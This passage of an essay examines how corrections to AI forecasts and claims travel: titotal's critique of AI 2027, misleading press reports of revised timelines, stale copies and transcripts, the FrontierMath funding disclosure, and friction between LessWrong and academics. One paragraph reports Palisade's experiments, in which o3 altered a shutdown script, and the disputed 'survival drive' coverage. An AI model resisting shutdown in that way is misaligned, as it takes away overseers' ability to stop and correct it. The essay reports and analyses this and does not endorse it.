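Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought it proved the opposite. The authors had published their model and code, a qualified stranger had criticized them thoroughly in public, and the authors had paid him and fixed some of the mistakes. "This is the peer! This is the review!" Mowshowitz wrote. He considered traditional peer review completely broken. He also thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics, when people have to make decisions about AI whether or not good models exist.

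A commenter on Mowshowitz's post answered that Cowen's point was about the order of events. A journal would have found reviewers before publication, and an editor would have decided whether the authors had dealt with their objections. Instead, the authors decided for themselves which criticisms to accept. Most people who saw *AI 2027* had neither the time nor the training to check the method, but they could see pages of supplementary research and would assume the work was sound. They were unlikely ever to see titotal's critique. The commenter added that journal review would not have stopped titotal from also writing one.

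The argument that critiques come after the publicity is hard to answer. titotal's critique took 77 days, less than the four months that Farquhar gave for a fast decision from a journal or conference, so the forum was probably quicker at finding the flaws. But the story got most of its publicity in that time. Mowshowitz thought it sensible for critics to wait until a claim has spread before they examine it, as titotal did, but waiting also guarantees that the critique appears after the claim has reached its audience.

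Peer review would also have delayed the warning by four months or more, a good part of the time available if the danger was as little as two years away. The authors could have published the story at once and sent only the timelines model to outside reviewers, with a label saying that nobody had checked it yet.

Mowshowitz made a small mistake when he passed on the critique, writing that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo replied in the LessWrong comments that he had moved it before publication. Mowshowitz also publishes the same posts on his own site, where readers don't see the LessWrong comments.

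### What the newspapers reported

The corrections eventually reached the press as part of a story about forecasters changing their minds. After the team released its new model, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. TechCentral.ie reported that the team now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

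AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to several of these reports. Some articles implied that the team had once been confident about 2027. Others compared the old forecast's most likely year with a median or similar figure from the new one, or presented Lifland's settings on the new website as Kokotajlo's view.

Comparing different statistics can make a forecast seem to change when it hasn't. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI (AI with roughly human-level general abilities) a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because that is when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent. A journalist who reported the most likely year in one article and the median in another a year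 later would announce a two-year delay, even though the forecaster's probabilities had stayed the same.

The forecasters' timelines had moved later, but by less than a comparison with 2027 suggests. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The AI Futures Project admitted it was partly to blame for the confusion, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

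Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of critics' corrections to the timelines model. His later changes had other causes, such as the new model's results. By the time a newspaper reported a single new date, that date reflected both the corrections and everything else the team had learned, so a reader could not have worked out that anyone had found a bug.

The shutdown experiments had a similar history in the press. In June 2025, before DeepMind's reply, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs an AI company, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that a model had rewritten its own code to avoid being shut down. In fact, o3 had changed a shutdown script on the computer it was using, not its own code. In October, three months after DeepMind's reply, the Guardian reported that AI models might be developing a "survival drive". The article mentioned unclear instructions as a possible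 explanation, along with Palisade's answer that they could not fully account for the results.

So DeepMind's objection had reached a national newspaper in some form, but under a headline about the idea it was meant to correct. Two articles can't show how the press as a whole treated the dispute. A proper comparison would require searching a news archive for articles containing both "Palisade" and "shutdown", then counting how many from after July 2025 mention ambiguous instructions or DeepMind's experiment, with syndicated copies counted only once. This would still miss videos and social media, where many people probably heard the claim first.

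### Copies that leave the corrections behind

Correcting a web page also doesn't change the copies that other people have already made. Late in 2025 the AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* saying that the authors had never been sure AGI would arrive in 2027. A copy of the scenario on a consultant's website, credited to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, has the original summary without that paragraph. It does keep the number of the footnote about the authors' later medians, which a careful reader could follow.

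Listeners get less of the correction than readers do. The podcast listing for AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* repeats the original summary and has neither the new paragraph nor the footnote number, even though the project published the podcast. Footnotes are a poor place for a caveat if people will hear the text. A narration service left out all 31 footnotes when it recorded the announcement of the team's new model, and noted this in the description.

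Interviews are harder still to correct. On the podcast Interesting Times, the columnist Ross Douthat questioned Kokotajlo about the scenario, which Douthat introduced as a forecast that "some kind of machine god" might exist by 2027. The University of Maryland's computer science department hosts a PDF transcript of the episode. Kokotajlo can update his own website but not that PDF, so a student who downloads it will get the conversation as it was in 2025.

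An academic paper that cites a forum post has a milder version of this problem. It describes the post as it was when the paper was written, and journals rarely change a paper because a web page has changed. If the paper links to the post, readers can at least check the current version.

### A quick take that made the news

A few sentences on LessWrong sometimes reach many more readers than a long critique. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. The same day, Epoch disclosed in a new version of its paper that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath.

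Few people noticed until January 2025, when meemi, a LessWrong user who had worked on the problems as a contractor, wrote a quick take about it. According to meemi, many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied on LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. TechCrunch reported the dispute within days, citing meemi's post and Besiroglu's reply.

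A journalist could explain this objection in one sentence and confirm it from Epoch's own paper. The claim involved a famous company, and Epoch had admitted its mistake under the name of a senior employee. titotal's critique has none of these advantages. A reporter would need to explain time horizons, doubling times and the difference between two kinds of growth before showing why the growth curve is a problem, and then add that the authors disagreed.

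The disclosure gave people a reason to want an independent test of o3's score, though it didn't show that the score was wrong. That is a much simpler message than a revised probability, so corrections about money and secrecy may reach the public more easily than corrections about method, even when the error in method is larger.

### Are the forums cut off from academic researchers?

Forum corrections may also fail to reach academics, who have corrections of their own to offer. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, argued in a series of threads on X that LessWrong seems designed to keep out people who start from different assumptions. He described an economist who published a theoretical paper arguing that alignment has a certain property if certain assumptions hold, then posted about it on LessWrong. Commenters attacked the assumptions instead of discussing what followed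 from them, and as far as Hadfield-Menell knew, the economist never worked on alignment again.

Habryka doubted the story, partly because Hadfield-Menell would not identify the economist and nobody could read the thread. He thought LessWrong was unusually good at separating "if X, then Y" from the claim that X is true.

Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mathematical model in which a robot tries to serve a person's goals without knowing at first what they are. He meant it as a precise language for comparing approaches to alignment. He said that people from LessWrong kept criticising it as a failed solution to the whole problem, and that repeatedly explaining the difference wore him out. He guessed that at least four in five trained researchers who tried to engage with the site would have a similar experience.

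Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on CIRL, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it. He thought readers were responding to Stuart Russell, a better-known co-author who had promoted CIRL to the public as the way to build safe AI. He added that Hadfield-Menell did not seem to have corrected the misreading on LessWrong itself. Hadfield-Menell asked why he would post on a site where leading figures were so dismissive of academics.

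Habryka's figures rebut the complaint that the forum ignored CIRL, but not the complaint that it misunderstood CIRL, since people can repeat the same misreading in 500 comments. Russell's public statements explain how the misreading arose, but people judging the paper could have checked the paper itself, and Habryka himself found its claims quite measured.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who knew both communities, thought both sides were partly right. Rohin Shah had published the correction on LessWrong, in a series of posts that stated the intended reading, but Chan recalled little discussion of it. He blamed MIRI for treating the work uncharitably, and researchers at Russell's centre, including himself, for not trying very hard to communicate. Hadfield-Menell had explained the idea to him in person several times, starting in about 2017, but Chan had never written it up.
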